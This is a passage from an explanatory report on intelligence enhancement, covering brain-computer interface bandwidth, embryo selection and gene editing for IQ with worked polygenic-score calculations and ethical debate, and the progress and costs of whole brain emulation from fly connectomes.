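Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, largely accepts the estimate for decisions but not what Zheng and Meister conclude from it. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision carries one bit. But the player also sees the animal, feels the ball and adjusts the throw, and a blind, paralysed person who told a robot "left" would miss most of the fun. Recording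 the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each group, would alone take about 465 bits per second. Although Angle has a financial interest in implants, this is a good argument for fast connections that restore sight or movement, but it doesn't show that they would help anyone think.

He also points out that a device may need to record a lot of data to extract a small amount of information. A speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate, even though the number is only a few characters long. People may therefore need implants with many electrodes just to communicate reliably at 10 bits per second.

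People may have a faster stream of thought that never reaches their hands or mouth. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open question because all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, but doubts that the stream could be thousands of times faster. Someone turning a Rubik's cube chooses only a few moves a second, and the fingers, spinal cord and practised habits fill in the rest. A scanner might detect an enormous amount of activity without finding any more decisions.

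An implant could still bring a modest gain. By Zheng and Meister's figures, people read roughly three to four times as fast as an expert types, and most people type much more slowly than an expert. If people could compose sentences as fast as they read them, a perfect implant might increase their output several times over. They can already get part of that gain by dictating.

Some companies hope to let people communicate without composing sentences. Bashkansky (2026) predicts in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* that within a couple of years people will mainly use their thoughts to talk to AI. Bashkansky's new employer, Conduit, is trying to turn signals recorded outside the head into text. In an imagined scene set in 2027, a researcher wearing a headband looks at some plots for ten seconds, and the system sends an AI agent a request to relabel them and describe each line. The request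 has about 120 characters, which at one bit per character comes to 12 bits per second. The imagined system would therefore be about as fast as good typing.

The system in the scene also predicts what the researcher would say, and sends the request without asking. Jiang argues that a brain signal becomes communication only when the person has recognised the decoded message and agreed to send it. People may prepare a word and then decide against it, or have a feeling they don't want to express. Prediction can save people effort, but the more the software predicts, the more they have to check.

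### Bostrom's objections

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence. *SRG 4* summarises his reasons as the health risks, the difficulty of competing with the eyes, ears and hands, and the likelihood that the brain has bottlenecks elsewhere.

Brain implants can seriously harm a healthy person. In 2014 the American neurologist Phil Kennedy, who was struggling to recruit patients, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his own brain so that he could study speech. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and within about three months doctors had to remove the electronics. A healthy person would need to expect a very large benefit to take such a risk. A device that worked through the skull could avoid much of this risk, which is a good reason for Merge Labs to try to build one.

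Bostrom's point about the senses applies whether or not a device needs surgery. Zheng and Meister estimate that each optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. An implant that provided perfect recall or fast arithmetic would mostly duplicate a phone, which people can replace every few years without an operation. The implant might save a few seconds per use, and as Engelbart argued, small savings in effort can change what people attempt. But a better phone could provide much of the same advantage.

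Bostrom thought faster input would do little for thinking unless the brain could also make sense of it faster. A student who received a whole textbook in one second would still have to understand it. He argued that making sense of information involves most of the brain, so speeding it up would mean replacing most of the brain, which amounts to building an artificial intelligence.

Bostrom also rejected the idea of downloading knowledge into the brain. Computers can share files because they use standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of storing concepts. Two people may both understand gravity without having matching sets of cells that represent it. An implant would therefore have to translate the idea into each user's own code, which nobody knows how to read. Even for a simple memory task, Hampson's group had to fit a separate model to each patient. Bostrom conceded that a brain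 might learn to use signals from a permanent implant, but only gradually, as people learn a language.

The best evidence against him comes from rats. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013), researchers recorded the firing patterns of rats that had learned a memory task with long delays. They then stimulated the same area with those patterns in other rats that had never experienced the delays. *Delaying memory decline* reports that this improved the second group's working memory, so at least some patterns work in more than one brain. But the rats only had to remember which of two levers they had pressed, and a pattern that distinguishes left from right is much simpler than an understanding of gravity.

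### Linking brain tissue to brain tissue

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also doubts that connecting people to computers would make them much better at solving hard problems, because programmers don't know how to write software that would be useful to a brain. He thinks connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue would be more promising, since nerve cells already organise themselves when they connect.

One version would add artificial links between regions of the same brain. Nerve fibres and their insulation fill about half of the human brain and use a lot of energy. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that long-distance communication matters for intelligence. Wires are faster than nerve fibres and can carry more information, so a surgeon might place electrodes in several regions and connect them with wires to let each region send signals to the others.

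Another version would link two people's brains, which could let them exchange signals faster than they can talk and perhaps share half-formed ideas they couldn't put into words. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need about a hundredth as many connections as linking regions within one brain, but he isn't sure it would make anyone much better at hard philosophical problems.

Human experiments have so far sent very little information between brains. In *BrainNet* (2019), Linxing Jiang and colleagues had two people watch a game like *Tetris* and decide whether a falling block needed turning. Scalp electrodes read each person's yes or no, and magnetic pulses made a third person see a flash of light for "yes". The third person, who couldn't see where the block had to land, made the right choice about 81 per cent of the time. The two senders could have passed on the same information much faster by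 speaking.

Benson-Tilsen says current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and guesses that links between brain regions would need more than a million to have a major effect on problem-solving. He also says current electrodes kill more nerve cells than they record from. If a million electrodes killed ten cells each, they would destroy only ten million of the brain's roughly 86 billion cells, but all in the regions the implant was supposed to improve. Electrodes also can't reproduce the chemical signals that cells send back to each other, which may be important for learning.

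A critic who researched brain enhancement for a few years before moving to AI safety thinks Benson-Tilsen underrates brain-computer interfaces. The critic points out that researchers have cautiously worked in the best-understood brain areas, such as those that control movement, and that these areas matter least for intelligence. The critic's alternative is to connect the areas used for reasoning to a computer that simulates extra brain tissue. If this worked at all, and gave someone the equivalent of ten times as much tissue, the critic would expect intelligence to rise by at least seven standard deviations within about a month.

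The critic also thinks a million connections may be more than anyone needs. Rosen and Halgren (2022) estimated in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* that a typical pair of areas on the same side of the brain shares only about 6,200 nerve fibres. At that rate, a million connections would match the natural wiring between about 160 pairs of areas. An implant with 10,000 connections might therefore be enough to test a link between two areas, if one electrode could do the work of one fibre.

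That is a good reason to begin with smaller experiments, but it gives little indication of how much they would achieve. The critic admits that nobody has tried anything like the simulated tissue. Benson-Tilsen replies that existing models of nerve cells may miss slow changes, over minutes and days, that thinking depends on. The million connections and the seven standard deviations are both guesses, and the second is far more ambitious.

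### From patients to healthy users

Medical trials won't lead directly to implants for healthy people. Regulators such as the FDA judge whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. Restoring someone's voice can justify brain surgery, but giving cursor control to someone who can already use a mouse probably can't. The trials also wouldn't show whether healthy people benefit, as the memory results make clear. Researchers could test memory stimulation on epilepsy patients because those patients needed electrodes anyway, but healthy volunteers would have to have surgery just for the experiment.

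American doctors can often use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, so a healthy person might one day get an implant that way. Devices that don't require surgery will probably reach healthy users sooner. In Qian (2026), *Can Ultrasound Brain-Computer Interfaces Overtake on the Bend?* (in Chinese), the founder of Gestala says the company will start with serious medical devices, then move to medical devices for the home, and then to consumer electronics. Its first product is for chronic pain, and the company hopes to get approval in the first half of 2028. China's medical regulator has recently issued two sets of guidelines that define medical brain-computer interfaces and set minimum requirements. A gadget sold for concentration or entertainment might not meet that definition.

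Consumer devices also raise concerns about mental privacy, meaning people's control over what others can learn from their brain activity. In Bashkansky's imagined scene, the researcher briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate while making coffee, and the AI agent starts preparing for the lunch without being asked. Some people would find this convenient, but an employer or advertiser could use the same data to learn things the person never meant to reveal.

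In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-medical use by children and young people, and warns employers not to use the technology to monitor productivity. The recommendation is not binding, so governments would have to pass their own laws to enforce it.

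A few governments had already acted to protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. The law may therefore not apply to a company that already knows who its users are and uses the data only to infer what they are thinking.

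## Embryo selection and gene editing

A brain implant has to work with a brain that has already developed. Embryo selection and gene editing would act on the genes that guide the brain's development, so any gain should last for life without a device. In embryo selection, parents who have several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) choose which one to implant. In gene editing, scientists change the DNA itself.

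Clinics have tested embryos for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis since the 1990s. Intelligence is much harder to predict, because thousands of genetic variants each affect it slightly and upbringing matters too. American companies have nevertheless begun to rank embryos by expected IQ. The best current estimates are that choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten adds about seven points in theory and perhaps five in practice. Some proposed methods might add fifty points, but they need techniques that nobody has yet made work in humans.

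### From DNA to a score

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. To build one for intelligence, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. For each of many common variants, they estimate how much higher or lower test results are for each copy a person carries. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers adjust the estimates to avoid counting one effect several times. Then they check the score on people whose data they didn't use to build it.

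An embryo can have zero, one or two copies of each version. Here is a made-up score with only three variants, in IQ points.

| Variant | Effect of each copy | Copies in embryo A | Copies in embryo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **+0.3** | **+0.5** |

To rank embryos, a laboratory takes a few cells from each one about five days after fertilisation and reads their DNA. Doctors then implant the highest-ranked embryo, and if that fails, they try the next.

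### The gain from ten embryos

Suppose a score explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, which is roughly what Benson-Tilsen assumes for a publicly available score. The expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos is:

1.54 × √0.12 × √0.5 × 15 = 1.54 × 0.346 × 0.707 × 15 ≈ 5.7 IQ points

The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of 0.12, or 0.346, so an embryo one SD higher on the score has an expected IQ 0.346 SDs higher. The factor of 0.707 is the square root of one half, because embryos with the same parents have only about half the variance in scores that strangers do. Multiplying by 15 converts SDs into IQ points.

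The first systematic estimate, in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), was higher. They simulated 10 million couples and found an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper. They concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Their simulation assumed that embryos' predicted IQs would vary with an SD of 7.5 points. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, the SD is only 3.7, so their estimate is better read as a limit that gains might approach as scores improve.

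### Correcting the estimate

Polygenic scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Parents who pass on variants linked to high test scores may also provide more books or a better school, and some of that advantage is then counted in the polygenic score as an effect of the variants. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same family, so this part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* notes that researchers have found such family effects most often for cognitive traits.

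Researchers at Herasight, an American company that sells embryo scores, measured the difference in 4,642 pairs of British siblings. Each extra SD of Herasight's score went with a test result 0.406 SDs higher among unrelated people and 0.355 SDs higher among siblings, about 12 per cent less. The same reduction would lower the 5.7 points to 5.0.

The best current scores more than make up for this. Herasight's score explained 16.4 per cent of the variance on the British test, which has only 13 questions. Luck strongly affects results on such a short test, and when people take it twice, their results correlate at only about 0.61. Genes affect ability but not luck on the day, so the researchers corrected for luck by dividing 0.355 by the square root of 0.607 to get 0.456. With ten embryos, that gives a gain of 7.4 points.

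A rival company, Nucleus Genomics, reported almost the same result. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's September 2026 model uses about 7 million variants and explains about 19 per cent of the variation within families. Nucleus advertises a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos, but parents who would otherwise have picked at random gain about half that, 7.2 points.

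Both companies have a product to sell, and both tested their scores on siblings from UK Biobank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Herasight also withheld details of how it built its score. One reviewer recommended rejecting the paper unless it included those details, but the journal published it without them and acknowledged that nobody else could verify how well the score predicts.

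The next table compares the gains under three assumptions.

| Embryos | Score explains 12% | Score explains 19% within families | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the gain from selection, so going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles it. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's opinion *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) also notes that many IVF cycles produce too few embryos for ranking to matter much.

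Some embryos also fail to implant. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and doctors transfer the embryos in order of rank until one succeeds, the expected gain falls from 7.1 points to 5.2 with ten embryos and from 5.4 to 3.0 with five.

The scores also tend to predict less well in people of non-European ancestry, because most of the DNA that researchers have used comes from people of European descent. In an American study of children, the association between Herasight's score and ability was 66 per cent as strong in African Americans as in European Americans, and 59 per cent as strong in East Asian Americans, though the study included only 136 East Asian Americans. At those rates, the 5.2 points would fall to about 3.4 for African Americans and 3.1 for East Asian Americans.

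*How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Parents often care about other things as well. If they gave equal weight to IQ and an unrelated disease risk, they would get only about 70 per cent of the possible gain in IQ.

All these figures are averages, and siblings differ widely for reasons no score can predict. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, which is typical, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would grow up to have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about two times in three. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, compares a gain of about 6 points with the 8 or so by which one person's results can differ between two tests. A couple therefore has good reason not to expect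 a visible difference in their child, but the average gain is still real, because luck on the day of the test cancels out over many children.

The gain would probably be fairly general. Siblings with higher Herasight scores also had more education, higher-status jobs and higher family incomes, though they were no happier. Five points is more than twice what an extra year near the end of compulsory schooling seems to add. But nobody has yet followed children born after this kind of selection to test the predictions.

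### What companies sell and what doctors recommend

*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the market began. Genomic Prediction tested embryos only for health, but customers could forward the raw data to Nucleus, which predicted IQ, height and handedness. Herasight then launched an IQ predictor that it said was worth six to nine points, and accused Nucleus of misleading customers. *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* reports that parents were paying up to $50,000 for such tests, and cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that the gain might be only three or four points.

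In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews American advertising, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. The division found no adequate evidence that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. This finding is consistent with the average gain of seven points, because a score can be useful on average and still usually miss the best of ten embryos. Nucleus plans to appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

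Medical societies oppose even the use of these scores to avoid disease. ASRM says doctors should not offer the tests as a clinical service, and that choosing traits such as intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG, 2024) also advises against offering them. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) argues that the scores can identify groups at risk but are highly unreliable for individuals. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that the dispute has exposed a divide among scientists.

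The United States has no federal law against ranking embryos by IQ. Live Science (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and France ban it, but that the bans have loopholes. For example, the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients in Britain were asking clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company.

The public may be more willing than the doctors to screen embryos for non-medical traits. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61 per cent of people were willing to do so. When 1,467 Americans chose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Earlier surveys found approval of 13 to 28 per cent, but respondents were asked about screening for intelligence in general rather than given a choice.

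### Repeated selection

To gain much more than seven points, people would have to do more than choose among the embryos that one couple happens to produce. Shulman discussed one way of doing this in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, and later developed it with Bostrom. It would work like this:

1. Scientists make a batch of embryos and pick those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs.
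3. They combine the sperm and eggs to make a new batch of embryos.
4. They repeat the process until the scores are high enough, then implant an embryo.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that the new sperm and eggs might mature within six months. Ten rounds could then take about five years, compared with about 250 years for ten human generations. But scientists would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the child would be less closely related to the couple raising it.

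Benson-Tilsen describes a version that doesn't use embryos. Scientists would make cells in a dish go through meiosis, the division that normally produces sperm and eggs, then keep the best cells, combine them and start again. He estimates very roughly that this could raise the score by more than ten SDs in a few months for about $100,000. With a correlation of about one-third between score and IQ, a gain of ten SDs in score would raise intelligence by 3.3 SDs, or 50 IQ points.

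If the score predicts 12 per cent less well within families, the 50 points in that calculation become 44. More importantly, nobody has ever had a score ten SDs above average, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond the people researchers have studied. Variants that each help slightly in ordinary people might help less, or do harm, when someone has nearly all of them.

### Choosing chromosomes

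People have 23 pairs of chromosomes, the long molecules that carry their DNA. Each egg or sperm gets one chromosome from each pair, usually after the two have swapped some sections. Without this swapping, a parent could produce 2²³, or about 8.4 million, different combinations. Only one of these would have the better chromosome from every pair, so a couple with ten embryos will almost certainly not have one with that combination.

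In chromosome selection, scientists would score each chromosome separately, isolate the best ones and put them together in one cell. If all chromosomes mattered equally, choosing the better one from every pair in both parents would raise the score by about 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for choosing the best of ten embryos. If the score explained 19 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, the 3.8 gain would add about 25 IQ points. Using chromosomes from more than two people could add more.

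Both methods rearrange DNA that already exists in healthy people, and neither requires knowing exactly which variants affect the brain. Moving a whole chromosome moves the useful variants along with everything near them.

### Editing many variants

Editing, unlike selection, requires knowing which variants affect a trait. A polygenic score often relies on a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with a nearby variant that does. Such a marker works well for ranking embryos, but editing it would not change the trait.

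The best-known editing tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of genetic material to guide a protein to a matching stretch of DNA. The protein cuts the DNA there or, in newer versions, changes a single letter. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, it would take 75 edits to add 15 points and 250 to add 50. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of causing no unwanted change, only 8 per cent of cells would have no unwanted changes after 250 edits. Scientists could reduce this problem by editing stem cells in a dish, reading their DNA and continuing only with the undamaged ones.

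Bostrom calls another form of editing "spell-checking". Everyone carries many rare mutations, most of them useless or slightly harmful, and scientists could replace these with the usual version. *SRG 4* lists this among his more interesting possibilities.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that scientists have now edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. But changing hundreds of variants at once is much harder than changing a few. Herasight considers it years away, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, although the company sells tests for embryo selection, the main alternative to editing.

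### The right chemical marks

A cell with an excellent genome might still not grow into a healthy baby. DNA carries chemical marks that help determine which genes are active, and sperm and eggs carry different marks. For some genes, only the copy from the mother or only the copy from the father should be active. A cell that has spent months in a dish may have the wrong marks, which can cause miscarriage or serious disease.

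Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck for changing the genes of future children is giving a lab-grown cell the epigenetic marks an embryo needs. These chemical marks help control which genes are active. Scientists don't fully know which marks are needed or how to set them. Cloning shows how hard it can be to reset a cell. The team that cloned Dolly the sheep made 277 attempts and got one lamb.

Chromosome selection might avoid part of the problem by taking chromosomes from natural sperm and eggs, which already have the right marks. Repeated selection depends on making new sperm and eggs from stem cells, which scientists have done in mice but not yet in humans. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that the first baby from such cells will be born in the mid-2030s.

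### Editing adult brains

Adults could consent to gene editing, and nobody would have to wait for them to grow up. But their brains have already developed, and some genes that affect intelligence act mostly before birth or in childhood, so changing those genes at 40 would be too late. An embryo begins as a single cell, so one successful edit reaches the whole body, whereas editing an adult's brain would miss many of its cells.

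Suppose a set of edits would add 30 points if made at conception. In an adult, the same edits might add about 7.5 points if half of the effect came from genes that are still active and half of the brain's cells received the edits. Editing tools can also damage DNA, and doctors can't discard a faulty brain the way they can discard a faulty cell. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the method is two or three standard deviations, but a much smaller gain seems likely.

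### The ethical dispute

Many variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for intelligence could have side effects. VUMC News' *Embryo screening for mental illness questioned* (2022) mentions a possible link between bipolar disorder and above-average intelligence. Herasight replies that harmful trade-offs are rare. It compared its IQ score with 20 psychological traits in American children and found that higher scores mostly went with fewer problems, such as less severe ADHD symptoms. But the children were nine and ten, and bipolar disorder usually appears later. For embryo selection the worry is modest, because the couple might have had the chosen child anyway. It is much more serious for someone with a score ten SDs above average, and Algernon's law gives more reason to expect drawbacks at that level.

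The child can't consent. ASRM worries that parents who have seen a score may push a child towards some activities and away from others, limiting the child's freedom to choose a life. However, nobody consents to their genes, and if the parents had picked another embryo, they would have had a different child, not the same child with a lower IQ. It is therefore hard to say that selection wronged the child who was born. This reply does not work for editing, because the same embryo might have developed without the edit, so a child harmed by a bad edit would have a clear complaint. Benson-Tilsen answers that scientists could also choose genes for exceptional health and sanity.

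D'Agostino (2026) objects in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Defenders can reply that rich parents also buy private schooling, and that prices may fall or governments may pay. But cheaper tests would still help people of African or East Asian descent less as long as the scores predict less well for them. Couples would also still need IVF, which is expensive, unpleasant and sometimes risky.

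For many critics, the strongest objection is historical. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the name of eugenics, many because officials had judged them "feeble-minded". *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'* (Ball, 2026) applies the term to the new services. According to *Nucleus Genomics*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer has called Nucleus a "new eugenics" company, while its founder, Kian Sadeghi, says that it only gives parents information. Some philosophers go further than Sadeghi. Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents have a moral reason to select the child they expect to have the best life, which can include selecting for intelligence.

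Unlike the people whom the state forcibly sterilised, parents who select embryos choose for themselves. That difference is very important, but some concerns remain. If most parents selected for intelligence, those who didn't might be blamed, and people with intellectual disabilities might get less support. A government could also begin to reward or require selection once the tests were routine.

The last objection is that a child takes about twenty years to grow up, which may be too slow to affect the development of AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably time, while the critic who favours brain-computer interfaces doubts there is time for even one generation. The delay also makes the method hard to improve. A company that ranks embryos in 2026 can't find out how intelligent they became as adults until the mid-2040s, and by then it will have replaced its score many times.

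## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, because it would copy an adult mind. Researchers would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would. This approach belongs to both the staged path and the artificial one, because the result would be a computer program copied from a person. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a roundworm with 302 neurons (nerve cells). But researchers have mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly and can use the map to predict some of what the fly does.

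### Scanning, tracing and running a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the standard plan in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. They distinguished a simulation, which only has to produce the same behaviour as the original, from an emulation, which also copies the internal processes that cause the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either have the memory or not.

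To scan a brain, researchers preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. This process destroys the brain. Most participants at the Oxford workshop thought the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The thinnest branches of a neuron can be 50 nanometres wide or less, compared with roughly 80,000 nanometres for a human hair.

Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Neuroscientists call the complete wiring diagram a connectome. Researchers must also work out what type each neuron is and how strongly it affects the others. A computer runs the resulting model by calculating from moment to moment how every neuron responds to the signals it receives. The model also needs a body, real or simulated, to sense and act.

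Bostrom wrote in The Conversation in 2014 that whole brain emulation would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. Researchers would have to know the brain's parts and the rules each part follows, but not why the whole brain can think. Similarly, a programmer can run an old computer game on a new machine by imitating the old processor, without understanding the game. The programmer can also ignore the electric currents inside the old chips, because only the stored bits affect the game.

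Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain has a level below which the details stop mattering, and conceded that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Most workshop participants placed this level between the firing of whole neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. This range is wide enough to leave open how much chemistry a scan would have to record.

### Maps of whole brains

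The British laboratory MRC LMB helped make all four of these maps, and its *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes how they have grown.

| Year | Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm | 302 |
| 2023 | Fruit fly larva | about 3,000 |
| 2024 | Adult female fruit fly (brain) | 139,255 |
| 2026 | Adult male fruit fly (brain and nerve cord) | 166,700 |

In the female fly, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) found 54.5 million synapses between the neurons, as they report in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Software traced the neurons in electron microscope images, and then researchers and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The corrections took 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

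The male fly's map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. It includes the brain and the nerve cord, which does the job of a spinal cord. The neck joining them is intact, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports 125 million connections.

Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains at this level of detail. The largest is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of its brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons, almost as many as a whole fly brain, and software found 523 million synapses in it. A human brain sample of about the same size contains roughly 16,000 neurons, but people had fully checked only 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report.

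### What a simulated fly can do

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the female fly's map to build the working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. In their model, each neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the charge, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 7 millivolts above the resting level, each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts, and neuron A has ten synapses on neuron B. Each time A fires, B's voltage rises by 3 millivolts, so three firings in quick succession make B fire too. If A fires slowly, B's charge leaks away between firings and B doesn't fire. Some neurons instead inhibit others by lowering their voltage.

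The map supplied the number of synapses, and software had predicted from the images which neurons excite and which inhibit. Shiu and colleagues left only one number adjustable, the strength of a single synapse. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, also became active. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs after they randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

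The researchers also tested the model against living flies. For 106 types of neuron, they compared the model's prediction with what happened when they switched on the same neurons with light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right 95 per cent of the time, but since only 14 types had any effect, answering "no" every time would have been right 87 per cent of the time. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm.

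Shiu and colleagues had similar success with the neurons that make a fly clean its antennae. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that another model accurately predicts which neurons respond to different sights, and that most published models cover simple functions that researchers already understood.

In 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of the model controlling a virtual body. Eon says, in an account reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the emulated brain's own circuits drove several behaviours. But Eon had connected the brain to the body using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to produce a desired result.

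Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body, and after similar training, the body walked. A virtual fly's ability to walk is therefore poor evidence that its simulated brain is accurate. Shiu told The Transmitter that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

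After the male fly's map came out, people posted videos of simulated flies playing video games such as *Beat Saber*. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most lacked a full loop from the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had learned one song and made little use of what it saw.

### From a fly to a human

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 620,000 times as many as the female fly's. It has roughly 170 trillion synapses, one million to three million times as many as a fly's, depending on the fly map used. Between 1986 and 2024, the largest complete map grew by a factor of about 460.

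Mapping costs have fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent maps of young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects around $1 by 2030. The next table applies these prices to larger brains.

| Brain | Neurons | At $100 per neuron | At $1 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
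| Fruit fly | 139,255 | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

These are probably underestimates for mammals, whose neurons are larger and more complicated in shape. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that photographing a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing another $7–21 billion. Since then, AI has reduced important tracing errors at least tenfold, and Zanichelli and colleagues think corrections now cost about as much as the images.

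A human map would depend even more on automation. Experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo written with help from Anthropic's Claude, estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would cost about $100 billion. A newer method, which might cost about $4 billion, uses a gel to swell the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original width. Synapses are then visible under much cheaper light microscopes, and coloured antibodies can show which chemicals are present. But the lower figure assumes researchers can combine this preparation with faster microscopes, which they have not yet done at the necessary resolution. The images would take up at least two zettabytes before compression,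 enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

Computers are less of an obstacle. In 2024 researchers ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at about 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. The model was not a copy of any particular person's brain. The memo's estimate for running a more realistic model at normal speed is about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $40,000 an hour.

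Smaller animals are much more practical to emulate. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that researchers could faithfully emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a bee, perhaps within a decade and for a few hundred million dollars.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

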